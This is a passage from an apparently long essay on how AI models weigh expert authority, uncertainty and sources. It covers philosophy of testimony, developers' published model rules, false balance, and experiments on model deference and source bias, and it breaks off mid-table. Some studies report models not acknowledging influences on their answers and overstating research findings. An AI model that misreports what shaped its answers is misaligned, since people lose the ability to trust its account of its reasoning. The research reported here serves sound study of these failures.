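Lackey's *Experts and Peer Disagreement* gives the view a philosophical basis by distinguishing two ways to treat an expert, the first of which is as an authority. Linda Zagzebski, adapting Joseph Raz's account of political authority, holds that an authority's word should replace the listener's own reasons. On this view, a patient shouldn't weigh a doctor's opinion against their own hunches, just as a driver who stops at a red light doesn't weigh the law against being in a hurry.

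The main argument for this is that people who mix their own judgement with a better judge's do worse. Zagzebski cites experiments in which a light flashes green 75% of the time and red the rest. Rats learn to choose green every time, and are right 75% of the time. People try to match the pattern and choose green about 75% of the time. If their guesses are otherwise random, they are right

0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.625

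or 62.5% of the time.

Lackey replies that this shows only that people should give a good expert's word a lot of weight. Someone who treats it as evidence strong enough to outweigh nearly everything else will do as well as the rats, and better if they make an exception when they know the expert is wrong. Treating experts as authorities also has ugly consequences. If a person raised among white supremacists sincerely judged that the group's teachers knew better than they did, it would be rational for them to believe whatever the teachers said. The view also doesn't help when two authorities contradict each other, because choosing between them means weighing evidence.

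Lackey would therefore treat every expert as an adviser. Jurors hear experts from both sides and reach their own verdict. Philosophers have disagreed about ethics for millennia, but hospitals still employ ethics consultants because they can help a family understand its options without telling it which one is right. Lackey argues that people can recognise a good adviser even when they can't tell which expert is right, because they can tell who explains the issues clearly, listens, and answers questions.

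An adviser must also know more than the conclusion. In one of Lackey's examples, Matilda, a cancer specialist, tells a patient that he has pancreatic cancer. She hasn't seen the test results and is only repeating what a competent colleague just told her. The diagnosis is correct and Matilda knows it, but Lackey thinks she shouldn't assert it as an expert, because she couldn't answer the patient's questions. An assistant that repeats the last line of an abstract is in the same position. If it has read the full trial report, it can tell the parent how many children took part and what happened to those who got a placebo.

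One objection comes from Hardwig, who thought laypeople often have no choice but to trust blindly. Someone who knows nothing about gunshot residue can't treat a forensic scientist's report as mere advice. Lackey answers that such a person may still have evidence about the scientist's reliability, sometimes strong enough to make deference almost automatic.

This answer is fair, but it raises the novice/expert problem again. Clinics also look for clarity, patience and attentive listening in a salesperson, and language models imitate all three well. Lackey also requires an adviser to be reliable, but reliability is the quality a parent is least able to observe. The adviser model is therefore more useful for guiding how an assistant should behave than for helping a parent choose whom to believe.

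### What developers tell their models to do

OpenAI publishes its rules for models in the Model Spec. An earlier version included principles headed "Seek the truth together". OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* described their aim as helping users make their own best decisions without steering them towards an agenda. TechRadar's *OpenAI just updated its 187-page rulebook* quoted a section in which OpenAI asked for "fairly representing significant viewpoints from reliable sources without imposing an editorial stance".

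Some of these rules are easier to override than others. In March 2026, OpenAI explained that truthfulness and objectivity are defaults that only an explicit instruction can change, while a model may adjust its tone and style to suit the conversation. It also promised never to intentionally compromise ChatGPT's objectivity through system messages, the instructions a company gives a model before the user types anything. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by the blogger thezvi, summarises an earlier version in which the rule about expressing uncertainty was among those a model could adjust to suit the conversation. An impatient user could therefore perhaps have led a model to drop its caveats without meaning to, though not its objectivity.

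OpenAI revised the document again on 18 August 2026. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the new version clarifies how models should handle false or unsupported premises and adds a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". Premises matter a great deal in medical questions. A parent who asks which clinic is best for treating autism with stem cells has assumed that the treatment works, and answering with a list of clinics would confirm that assumption.

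In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) set out how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave. They want Claude to respect people's right to reach their own conclusions, and to present several perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus. They worry that a model which nudges so many people towards its own views could have an outsized effect on society. They also want Claude's confidence to match the evidence even when that means disagreeing with an official scientific or government body, as it would with the CDC's page on autism. Anthropic uses the document at several stages of training, and Claude uses it to produce training examples.

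The US government has rules too, but only for the models its agencies buy. President Trump's executive order of July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, requires these models to prioritise historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and to acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. They must also be neutral and nonpartisan, and must not favour "ideological dogmas", a term the order applies to diversity, equity and inclusion. In December 2025 the White House budget office told agencies to write these principles into their contracts.

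Few people would object to acknowledging uncertainty, but the order doesn't settle how much there is. An official could defend the CDC's sentence that studies "have not ruled out" a link between vaccines and autism as this kind of acknowledgement. Companies have a similar problem with the word "bias". *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users' political views*, a news report on the company's research into political bias, pointed out that OpenAI never defined the term. OpenAI's tests looked for behaviours such as expressing personal political opinions and covering only one side of a contested topic. A model that learns to avoid one-sided coverage still needs a way to recognise which topics have only one well-supported side.

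Publishing rules also doesn't guarantee that models will follow them. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) tested OpenAI's models on 596 prompts covering every part of the Model Spec that concerns text conversations. GPT-4o complied 72% of the time, GPT-5 Thinking 89% and GPT-5.4 Thinking 87%. GPT-5 Thinking graded all the answers, including its own. The prompts were simple, and Guo and Wolfe warn against taking the absolute scores too seriously. *SpecEval* (2025), an outside audit of 16 models, found gaps of up to 20% in how well different companies' models followed such rules.

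### False balance

Journalists left the verdict to the reader long before chatbots did, often with bad results. According to Time, the media scholar Matt Carlson identified one reason they like the approach. A reporter who quotes a source doesn't have to work out whether the source is right, and can point to the source if anyone complains. An assistant that writes "some experts believe" gets the same protection.

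The best-known study of the damage balanced reporting can do is by Maxwell Boykoff and Jules Boykoff (2004). They took a random sample of 636 news articles on global warming published in the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post*, the *Los Angeles Times* and the *Wall Street Journal* from 1988 to 2002. They recorded how much attention each article gave to two views, that humans contribute to warming and that natural changes explain all of it. About 53% of the articles gave the two views roughly equal attention. Another 35% mentioned both but emphasised the human contribution, 6% presented only the human contribution, and 6% mostly cast doubt on it. Over much the same period, 97% of the research abstracts that took a position endorsed human-caused warming. The reporters followed a professional rule about fairness and gave readers a false picture of the science. In a later study, Maxwell Boykoff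 found that this kind of balance declined in US newspapers in 2005 and 2006, so the habit can change.

Boykoff and Boykoff measured only the content of articles. Graham Dixon and Christopher Clarke (2013) tested the effect on readers by randomly assigning 327 people to read different news articles. Those who read claims both for and against a link between vaccines and autism were less certain that vaccines don't cause autism and more likely to think experts were divided. The belief that experts were divided seemed to explain the lower certainty.

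Giving readers the true figures doesn't fully solve the problem. The psychologist Derek Koehler (2016) told people how a panel of economists had voted on several questions, some of which were nearly unanimous and others split. One group saw only the vote counts, while a second group also saw a comment from one economist on each side. The second group thought the economists agreed less overall, and distinguished less clearly between the settled questions and the disputed ones. They were also less likely to think that experts agreed enough on the settled questions to guide government policy.

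The natural way for an assistant to present a disagreement is to summarise the best argument on each side and then say which side more experts support. Koehler's results suggest that many readers will remember the two arguments but give too little weight to the difference in support. An assistant would do better to give the minority view less space, or to begin with how far experts agree and explain the minority's argument only if it bears on the user's decision.

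### Wikipedia's due-weight rule

Wikipedia's editors take a middle position between ruling on disputes and giving every side equal time. Their policy is to represent every significant view published in reliable sources, in proportion to its prominence in those sources. A view's popularity with the general public or the editors doesn't count. The article about the Earth therefore doesn't mention people who think it is flat, though they have their own article.

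The policy includes a test from Wikipedia co-founder Jimmy Wales. If most people in a field hold a view, an editor should easily find it in standard reference works. If a significant minority holds it, an editor should easily be able to name prominent supporters. If an editor can do neither, the view probably belongs to a tiny minority, and a general article should leave it out. An assistant could apply this test to nearly any scientific question in one search.

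Due weight would have prevented most of what Boykoff and Boykoff found. It also suits an assistant because it doesn't require a verdict on who is right. But it works only when the published record fairly reflects the evidence, and sometimes it doesn't. In Greenberg's study of muscle disease, nearly all the citations went to the few papers that supported the β amyloid claim. An editor who gave each side space in proportion to its citations would have written an article that was almost entirely wrong about the state of the evidence. For a specialised claim like that one, an assistant should count the studies that contain data before deciding how much space to give each side.

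Wikipedia can leave a fringe theory out of a general article and cover it in a separate one, but users may ask an assistant about the theory directly, often because they have just come across it. Leaving it out wouldn't answer them. The right answer is a full and fair description that says early on how few specialists accept the theory.

### Telling people that experts agree

If quoting both sides makes people underestimate how much experts agree, telling them the level of agreement should correct the underestimate. Bojana Većkalov, Sandra Geiger and colleagues (2024) tested this with 10,527 people in 27 countries. Some participants read that 97% of climate scientists agree that human-caused climate change is happening. Others also read that 88% agree it is a crisis. A control group read neither statement.

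The first message had a substantial effect on what people thought scientists believed. The effect was 0.47 standard deviations, so the average person who read it gave a more accurate answer than about 68% of the control group. Its effect on people's own beliefs about climate change was much smaller, between 0.06 and 0.10 standard deviations, and it had no direct effect on their support for public action. Adding that scientists see a crisis made no difference. The messages worked better on people who started out with the least accurate ideas, including those who were right-leaning or had little trust in climate scientists.

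These results suit an assistant that wants to inform people without pushing them, because many people who learned about the consensus evidently still disagreed with it. However, the participants were volunteers recruited online, and the study measured their answers just after they read one short message.

Correcting a misperception of expert opinion can change behaviour when the decision is personal. In the Czech Republic, Vojtěch Bartoš and colleagues (2022) surveyed 9,650 doctors and found that 90% trusted the COVID-19 vaccines. Members of the public most commonly guessed 50%. Telling a random group of them the true figure raised vaccination by about four percentage points, and the effect lasted for the nine months of the study. Bartoš and colleagues suggested that media reports may have created the impression that doctors were divided.

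But the figure has to be real. Both experiments relied on careful surveys or reviews, which don't exist for most medical questions, including stem cells and autism. An assistant that invents a percentage, or derives one from a search engine's count of papers, would be using an effective method of persuasion without the facts to justify it. It should instead name the bodies that agree and say that nobody has counted the specialists.

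### Likely, rare and other vague words

Most answers describe uncertainty in words such as "likely" or "may", which different people understand differently. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change gives its words fixed meanings:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Extremely likely | 95–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
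| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

David Budescu and colleagues (2014) asked people in 24 countries what the panel's sentences meant to them. In 17 languages, people tended to give probabilities closer to 50% than the panel intended, taking "very likely" to mean something less likely and "very unlikely" to mean something more likely. When the sentences included numbers as well as words, people's interpretations moved closer to the official meanings.

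The same confusion occurs in medicine. Under European rules, a "common" side effect is one that affects between 1% and 10% of patients, and a "rare" one affects fewer than one in 1,000. Peter Knapp and colleagues (2004) described the side effects of statins to 120 people taking them. Those told that constipation was "common" put the risk at 34% on average, while those given a number put it at 8%. For pancreatitis, a "rare" side effect, the averages were 18% and 2%. People given numbers still overestimated the risk of pancreatitis, but by much less.

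An assistant that describes uncertainty in words should therefore add a number whenever it has one. In five experiments with 5,780 people, one of them on the BBC News website, Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues (2020) found that giving the uncertainty around a figure reduced trust in it only slightly, although companies sometimes worry that admitting uncertainty will make users trust them less. Most of the reduction came from verbal statements, such as a warning that the true number could be higher or lower, while numerical ranges had little effect on trust.

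The climate panel's scientists also rate how much evidence there is and how far it agrees, separately from the probability of an outcome. Assistants could usefully do the same. "Limited evidence, high agreement" describes a field in which a few small studies all found the same thing. An assistant that calls this "strong consensus" leaves out how little evidence there is.

### What makes people trust an answer

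Citations, as well as wording, affect how far people believe an assistant. Yifan Ding and colleagues (2025) showed people a chatbot's answers with no links, one link or five. People trusted the answers more when there were links, even random ones that had nothing to do with the question. People who opened the links trusted the answers less. Mihran Miroyan and colleagues (2025) found much the same in *Search Arena*, a collection of conversations in which users compared two search-based assistants and voted for the better answer. Users preferred answers with more citations, including citations that didn't support the claims beside them.

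A company that trains its models on users' votes could teach them to add links as decoration. A parent would find it more useful to have one link beside the most important claim, with a short description of the page, such as "a trial of 180 children, half a page in plain English".

General warnings don't seem to make people more careful. In 2023, researchers in Germany showed 508 adults a chatbot's answer about nanoparticles in sunscreen. Half of them also saw a notice that the chatbot's data sources were unknown and might be of poor quality. The notice made no meaningful difference to how trustworthy people found the chatbot or how credible they found the information. Many people hadn't taken it in, but the result was the same among those who had. In a second experiment, 1,059 adults read the same text, attributed to either a chatbot or a human scientist. They trusted both, rating the scientist's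 trustworthiness at 5.6 and the chatbot's at 5.1 on average on a seven-point scale.

An American experiment found a similar gap. In *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg randomly assigned 1,502 adults to be told that some advice came from a nurse, from an "AI nurse" with medical training data, or from ChatGPT. On a five-point credibility scale, the nurse's advice averaged 3.53, the AI nurse's 3.13 and ChatGPT's 3.21. More surprisingly, the label suggesting medical specialisation did not make the AI nurse's advice seem more credible than ChatGPT's.

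The content of the advice mattered about as much as its source. Landrum and colleagues used accurate advice that either matched common sense, such as going to hospital with chest pain, or went against it, such as treating the pain as acid reflux because the patient's circumstances made a heart attack unlikely. People found the counterintuitive advice less credible whoever gave it, and the gap was more than twice as large for chest pain (0.48 points) as for a question about diet (0.20). A parent who has watched a dozen videos of grateful families may find it counterintuitive that the treatment is unproven, and the stakes are high. The parent may not believe an assistant that merely states this fact, so the assistant needs to explain why the videos are weak evidence.

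Landrum and colleagues also found that people who were sceptical of doctors tended to rate the AI nurse as more competent than others did. The correlation was only 0.18, and it didn't hold for ChatGPT. But if it is real, some families whom a paediatrician can't persuade might listen to an assistant. That would be an opportunity, but it would also make the assistant's mistakes more harmful, because these families are the least likely to check them with a doctor.

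### Answers that are too sure

Models tend to make research sound more conclusive than it is. Uwe Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee (2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original scientific texts. They looked for changes such as turning "the treatment helped the patients in this trial" into "the treatment helps patients". DeepSeek, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 made claims broader than the original in 26% to 73% of cases. In a comparison with human-written summaries, the models' summaries had nearly five times the odds of containing an overly broad claim. Asking the models for accuracy made the problem worse, possibly because it led them to write more confidently. These models are now old, but if newer ones make the same mistake, users would rarely notice it because the change in any one sentence is so small.

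Kaitlyn Zhou and colleagues (2024) found that models seldom expressed uncertainty unless asked to. When they were asked, an average of 47% of their confident answers were wrong. Zhou and colleagues traced part of this overconfidence to training, in which human raters tend to mark down answers that express doubt.

A model can be unsure because it hasn't learned something or because nobody knows it, and an assistant needs to tell users which. Polina Kirichenko and colleagues (2025) included questions of the second kind in *AbstentionBench*, a test of whether models decline to answer when they should. Across 20 models, larger ones did hardly any better than smaller ones. Extra training in step-by-step reasoning made models 24% worse at declining on average, although it improved their answers to answerable questions. This may be because such training mostly uses problems with a correct answer,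 so a model learns that there always is one.

Saying "I'm not sure" helps when an assistant has reason to say it. Sunnie Kim and colleagues (2024) had 404 people answer medical questions using an imaginary AI search engine. When its answers began with phrases like "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with it less and got more questions right, apparently because they stopped accepting some of its mistakes. Impersonal phrases, like "it's not clear, but", had a weaker effect that could have been due to chance. But the first-person version is misleading when science hasn't answered the question, because it suggests a better-informed source would know.

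### Two answers for the parent

Here is the kind of answer that a parent who asks whether stem cells help with autism might easily get:

> Experts are divided on stem cell therapy for autism. Some studies suggest it may improve communication and social skills, while others have found limited evidence. Leading clinics report promising results, but regulators urge caution. It may be an option for some families, but it's best to consult a qualified healthcare professional before deciding.

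These sentences would be hard to prove false, but they would mislead the parent. "Experts are divided" counts the clinics as experts. "Limited evidence" could describe a treatment that nobody has tested properly, but researchers have run a good trial of this one and found no overall benefit. The answer doesn't mention that the clinics earn money from the treatment, and both uses of "may" could mean almost any probability.

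A better answer might be:

> Nobody has shown that stem cells help autistic children, and the largest careful trial found no overall benefit. In that trial, which Duke University published in 2020, 180 children received either cord blood or a placebo, and six months later the cord blood had made no clear difference to their social skills. Children without an intellectual disability may have improved a little, but it would take another trial to confirm that. An earlier Duke study of 25 children had looked promising, but it had no comparison group. Duke has since licensed cord blood technology to a company, so it had something to gain from a better result. Clinics that sell stem cells say the treatment works, but they profit from saying so and rely mostly on family stories and studies without a comparison group. The US Food and Drug Administration has approved no such treatment for autism,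 and India allows it only in approved trials. Jeremy Snyder, a university researcher who studies how these treatments are sold, thinks there is real science here but also a lot of hype. I found no survey of autism specialists, so I can't say what share of them agree. Nobody yet knows whether some children benefit or what the long-term risks are. Whether to pay for it is up to you. If you are considering a clinic, you could ask for a controlled trial of the exact product it uses.

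The first sentence states the main finding because some parents won't read any further. The assistant gives the two sides unequal space and states each side's interests, including Duke's, which make its disappointing result easier to believe. It gives a count of children where it has one, acknowledges that it has no count of specialists, and distinguishes what it couldn't find from what nobody knows. It leaves the decision to the family without presenting the evidence as evenly balanced.

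The better answer is about four times as long as the poor one, and a company that wants short replies would be tempted to trim it. The sentence about the earlier Duke study of 25 children would probably go first, because the study's result didn't hold up. But the parent will need that sentence if a friend says her own son began to talk after an infusion. The friend is probably telling the truth, as the families in that study were.

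## How the name of a source changes a model's answer

When an assistant describes a dispute, it gives each side some weight. If models weighed names and credentials sensibly without guidance, developers would need few rules about whom to believe. Researchers test how models weigh names by changing only the name attached to a claim. If the answer changes, the model has a source preference. This preference can be reasonable, since a birth registry is a better source for someone's date of birth than a stranger is. It becomes authority bias when the name sways a judgement that should rest on the content.

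### Governments, newspapers and strangers

To stop models from relying on what they had learned in training, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, used 7,440 pairs of conflicting facts about people, companies and other things that don't exist. A pair might give the same woman two different nationalities. The sources were fictional too, and included government offices, newspapers, private individuals and social media accounts such as @GrantedMortal7505. Each model chose between two tables that differed in a single fact, first with no sources and then with a source for each table. The model's preference for the first source over the second was

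P(first fact, with sources named) − P(first fact, with no sources named)

If a model gives the first of two facts a probability of 50% without sources, and 65% when a government office supports it and a stranger supports the other fact, the model's preference for the government office is 15 percentage points. Schuster and colleagues averaged this preference over all the pairs. They showed each pair in both orders because models often favour an option because of its position.

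The study covered 13 open-weight models, which anyone can download, from the Qwen2.5, OLMo-2, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families. All are now old, and most are small. Every model favoured a fact with a source over one without. Overall, the models ranked government sources first, then newspapers, then individuals and social media accounts. Of the 13 models, 11 preferred both government sources and newspapers to both individuals and social media accounts. Models also favoured newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers, but academic titles made little difference.

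The order is reasonable for facts like these. The weak effect of titles may be reasonable too, because someone with a doctorate is not much more likely to know where a company has its headquarters. The result doesn't show that models would ignore a medical degree on a medical question. But a fixed preference for governments would have misled a model that read the CDC's changed page on vaccines and autism. Schuster and colleagues also warn that interest groups can capture institutions.

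The models also chose one fact over another too often. When two equally plausible facts come without sources, nobody can tell which is right, yet most models seldom selected the option "Can't be answered". Its average probability ranged from 0.2% in two of the OLMo-2 models to 59% in Qwen2.5 32B.

### Repetition against credibility

Schuster and colleagues then set a government office against social media accounts and repeated the accounts' claim in three ways:

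- The same account's table appeared twice. This moved the models' preferences by 30 points on average.
- Two accounts each supplied an identical table, which moved them by 34 points.
- A single table named both accounts, which moved them by 6 points.

Every model switched to the social media claim in the first two cases, but in the third the models kept their preference for the government. The second and third cases contain the same evidence, two accounts against one office, so the models were responding to repeated text much more than to the number of sources. Goldman warned about this mistake with the guru's followers. People also tend to find a statement more believable after hearing it twice. Telling the models that repetition shouldn't influence them helped, but usually not enough to restore their original preferences. Further training worked better, though Schuster and colleagues tried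 it on only one small model.

An assistant that searches the news will see many copies. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, took 200,000 English news articles and found a near-copy from another outlet for 18.9% of them. They then showed four models false claims about invented people, in reports from invented outlets, and recorded how often each model accepted the claim:

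| Model | One report | Three identical reports | Three identical reports and a note that they share one source | Three differently worded reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6% | 71% | 74% | 34% |
| phi4 14B | 21% | 90% | 82% | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 79% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 0% | 100% |

The two small models treated copies as confirmation and ignored the note. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most capable of the four, used the note but overcorrected, answering "False" to 90% of the claims, although a single unconfirmed report is no evidence that a claim is false. When it could also answer "Unsure", it did so every time. A plain table showing that all three reports came from the same wire story worked almost as well as the note. Without the note or the table, Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted every claim that came in three different wordings, which three outlets can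 easily produce by rewriting one press release about a stem cell clinic.

Models don't always give repeated messages full weight. In *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, Kawada and Kellis (2026) tested twelve models and found that successive messages had less effect together than the sum of their separate effects. In *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) compared models' estimates with exact probabilities. They found that models could follow the rule "count each source once" without getting closer to the right probability, and could get closer without following it.

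### The right journal for the subject

Real names carry more information than invented ones. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) gave twelve models pairs of texts with the same content but different real sources, and asked them to choose the better one. The models were mostly small, with GPT-4.1 Mini among the strongest.

The models' preferences depended sensibly on the subject. When asked to recommend papers for a seminar, they chose the one labelled *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time if the papers were about health, but only 19% if they were about computer vision. Anderson recommended matching credentials to questions in this way, which many people fail to do when, for example, they trust a famous chemist's claims about vitamins. But the general science journal *PNAS* ranked highly in every field, and *Symmetry*, a physics and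 mathematics journal, ranked above a specialist translation conference for papers on computational linguistics.

Models were less consistent when Khan and colleagues replaced some names with facts about the source. All the models favoured venues with a higher h5-index, which is an h-index for papers from the past five years, but they differed on whether to prefer news sources with more followers or fewer. They also responded differently to the year a source was established than to its age in years, though the two are equivalent. GPT-4.1 Nano chose Associated Press Fact Check 80% of the time under its name and 53% of the time under its handle on X, so it didn't reliably connect the two. The same weakness might help an impostor with a convincing handle.

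A source's name could also outweigh its content. For 3,855 news events, models chose between articles from left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets. Most of the larger models favoured articles from the left-leaning and centrist outlets. When Khan and colleagues swapped the outlets' names, the models' choices shifted with the names, and articles from right-leaning outlets were chosen much more often under a left-leaning or centrist outlet's name. Telling the models not to favour any source had little effect and sometimes strengthened the preference. Yet telling GPT-4.1 Nano to prioritise price when choosing between Amazon sellers increased how often it chose the cheapest offer from 48% to 70%. It seems easier to get a model to attend to something than to ignore something it has already read. Hiding the names while a model judges the content is therefore safer than asking it to disregard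 them.

### Wrong answers from experts

In *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, Bajaj and Tiganj (2026) asked Grok-3 Mini, Llama 3.3 70B, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek V3.1 yes-or-no questions. They told the models that a group of experts, friends or other language models had all given the same answer. Half of these answers were wrong.

When nine experts were wrong, the models agreed with them on 37% of reading comprehension questions, 39% of reasoning questions and 64% of moral questions. When the wrong answers came from nine language models instead, the models agreed on 16%, 16% and 39%. Friends had about as much influence as language models. Some of these mistakes would have happened anyway, since the models got 10–12% of the reading questions wrong without any advice. In a second experiment, the models received conflicting advice from one person and one language model. They rarely changed their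 original answers, but when they did, they moved towards the person in 81–95% of cases if that person was an expert and 28–40% if it was a friend.

Deferring to the experts isn't necessarily authority bias, because the models had no way to know that the experts were right only half the time, and nine real experts who agree usually are right. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) argue in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* that a change of answer should be judged by the evidence available at the time, not by whether the new answer is correct. By that standard, the models failed most clearly on the reading questions, where they could have checked the passage in the prompt.

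Probability theory gives a more exact standard. Suppose a source is right with probability r on a question with n options, and its mistakes fall evenly on the wrong ones. Kawada and Kellis show how a rational reader would then compare the source's answer with their own:

new odds = old odds × r/(1 − r) × (n − 1)

Suppose a question has ten options and a model is 80% sure of its answer, with the other 20% spread evenly over the remaining nine. If a source gives a different answer, the odds of that answer against the model's start at 2.2 to 80, or 1 to 36. A source that is right 90% of the time multiplies those odds by 9 × 9 = 81, which makes its answer more than twice as likely as the model's. The model should then switch, even if the source is wrong this time. If the source is right half the time, the odds become 1 to 4, and if it is right 20% of the time, they become 1 to 16, so the model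 should keep its answer in both cases.

Ravikiran and Vohra (2026), in *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers*, ran almost this test on newer models. They took multiple-choice questions that a model had answered correctly, told it that a source had chosen a particular wrong option, and counted how often it switched to that option:

| Model | Source right 20% of the time | Source right 50% of the time | Source right 90% of the time | "A subject expert" |
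|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3% | 2% | 20% | 37% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1% | 9% | 59% | 66% |
| GPT-5.4 | 7% | 7% | 10% | 17% |
| Qwen3 32B | 27% | 28% | 26% | 37% |

Gemma 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 responded in roughly the right way to a source's stated record. Qwen3 followed a bad source as readily as a good one, which is clearly a mistake. GPT-5.4 hardly responded at all. It probably should have, because it got only 46% of the questions right on its own. In all four models, the bare word "expert" had more influence than a stated record of 90% accuracy. Someone who claims to be an expert may be right much less often than that, so the label seems to get too much weight here. Across the four models, a wrong answer from an expert changed 41% of correct answers, while one from "most people who saw this question" changed 12.5%. It is sensible to prefer an expert to a crowd of unknown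 people, but the size of the effect is worrying. Ravikiran and Vohra turned off step-by-step reasoning where they could, and models might do better with it.

A vague claim of authority can be enough to change a model's answer. In *Authority Bias in Language Models*, Kumar and Chopra (2026) gave models trivia questions with a note that attributed a wrong answer to "the verified source". In seven of eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20, the note overturned 45% to 88% of previously correct answers. The eighth, Gemini 3.1 Pro, showed no increase in wrong answers, so this weakness isn't inevitable.

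Shapira and colleagues tested more recent models: Anthropic's Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, and the Terra and Luna versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. All of them followed a source more often as its stated accuracy rose, and they tended to side with a credible source over the user. But the models differed greatly in how easily they changed their answers. Opus 5 adopted a user's suggestion 21% of the time, and Sonnet 5 adopted it 78% of the time. When a more credible source made the same suggestion, these rates rose to 27% and 98%. Half of the suggestions were correct answers to questions the model had got wrong, so Opus 5 rejected useful corrections as well as mistakes.

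Researchers disagree about whether developers can reduce a model's deference to users without making it less responsive to reliable sources. Shapira and colleagues found that disabling the parts of a model that support deference to users had both effects. Kumar and Chopra, however, could suppress either deference to a source or deference to users in three open models while leaving most of the other in place. These results are compatible if the two kinds of deference depend on some, but not all, of the same parts of a model. In either case, a model that has learned not to flatter its users may still defer to an unreliable web page.

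### The author's nationality

Some labels should not affect a judgement. In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, Germani and Spitale (2025) had four models (o3-mini, DeepSeek Reasoner, Grok 2 and Mistral) write 4,800 short statements on 24 social and political topics. The models then rated how much they agreed with each statement under ten descriptions of its author, 192,000 ratings in all.

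Average agreement was above 90% when no author was named, but it fell in all four models when the author was "a person from China". It fell most in DeepSeek Reasoner, a Chinese model, by an average of about 6 points overall and 24 points on international politics. On that subject, Grok 2's agreement fell by 14 points and o3-mini's by 3. Individual cases were far more extreme than these averages. DeepSeek Reasoner's agreement with a statement in favour of Taiwan's independence was 85% when the statement came from "a person" and 0% when it came from a person from China. According to *AI Evaluates Texts Without Bias*, a University of Zurich news release about the study, the model's agreement fell by up to 75% on topics like this.

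Germani and Spitale think the models linked the author to their government's view and scored the statement lower because it didn't match. The same thing happened with an American author. Grok 2 gave a statement supporting universal public healthcare 95% when it was attributed to "a person" and 0% when attributed to a person from the United States. A mismatch like this might be a reason to doubt who wrote a text, but it isn't a reason to disagree with what the text says.

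These models date from early 2025 or before. In a larger and more recent test, Satla and Nagaraj (2026) told models either that they had written an answer or that another model had (*Labels, Sources and Routes*). Across 40 model versions, ratings were only 0.1 points higher on a seven-point scale for answers labelled as the model's own. In a matched comparison, 34 versions corrected every wrong answer under either label. These results are encouraging, but the test didn't include nationality, and a mild label may have less effect than a politically charged one.

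### What models state and what they do

Asking a model which sources it favours is an unreliable guide to its behaviour. Schuster and colleagues asked their 13 models directly which of two sources was more credible, for 15 kinds of comparison. In 139 of the 195 cases, the model stated the same preference it had acted on, but more strongly. In 38 cases, it stated the opposite preference. Gemma 3 27B had favoured younger people over older ones when choosing between facts, but favoured older people when asked. Khan and colleagues found similar reversals. GPT-4.1 Mini chose accounts with fewer followers when asked directly, but gave more weight to accounts with more followers when comparing articles.

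Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026), in *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, asked 13 models a question with a numerical answer, told them that a real news site, one of 132 tested, gave a different figure, and asked again. The size of the change correlated at only 0.03 with the site's published reliability ratings and 0.07 with its popularity. Newer and larger models were better at recognising when a claim would bring them closer to the truth, but no better at distinguishing reliable sites, where GPT-5 scored about the same as GPT-3.5.

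Schuster's models had shown a clear order of preference among sources, but the sources were invented and had names like "Civil Registry" that show what kind of source they are. A news site's name doesn't show whether the site checks its facts, so the model has to remember the site's reputation and then use it. Ashkinaze and colleagues found weaknesses at both steps. When models had to rate a site before answering, their ratings correlated moderately with the published ones (0.41). The changes in their answers then correlated with their own ratings at 0.46, so they only partly acted on a judgement they had just made. Asking for the rating first still helped a little.

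Pradhan and Goley's models also failed to act on a problem they had flagged, relying on an impossible statistic after questioning it. Kawada and Kellis found a more extreme case in logic problems, where a model correctly rejected every invalid answer when asked to check it but adopted all of them when they were presented as suggestions.

Models also often fail to report that a suggestion has influenced them. In *Did the Model Use That?* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 acknowledged the influence in 10% of the cases where a suggestion had affected its answer, and GPT-6.1 Sol did so in 17%. GPT-5.5 acknowledged it in 55%, but also reported an influence in 23% of the cases where there was none. Suggestions rarely changed these models' answers to trivia questions. But a parent who asks an assistant whether a clinic's impressive name affected its advice can't rely on the reply. Asking the original question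 again without the clinic's name would be more informative.

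## Which papers and scholars models recommend

Users also ask assistants to name papers and experts; a parent, for example, might ask for the best paper on stem cells and autism or a list of the leading experts. A model could answer by looking for good work or by repeating famous names. Good work often becomes famous, so it takes an experiment to tell which the model is doing.

### Swapping the prestige of papers

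In *Authority Bias in Conversational Search Engines for Academic Paper Recommendation* (2026), Jinadu, Ghazvinian and colleagues changed the signs of a paper's prestige while keeping its content fixed. They wrote 250 research questions on 25 computer science topics and matched each question with ten papers: three prestigious, three middling, two obscure and two recent. They gave eight models each paper's title, abstract, year, venue (the journal or conference that published it) and citation count, along with its authors' affiliations and h-indexes, and asked them to recommend the paper that best answered the question.

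Each model chose once with the real data, once after prestigious and obscure papers had swapped data, and once after middling papers had received inflated data. One question asked how to analyse product reviews that contain conflicting opinions. Three of its ten papers looked like this:

| Paper | Data | Venue | Citations | Highest h-index among authors | Authority score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
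| A | Real | NAACL | 767 | 167 | 0.91 |
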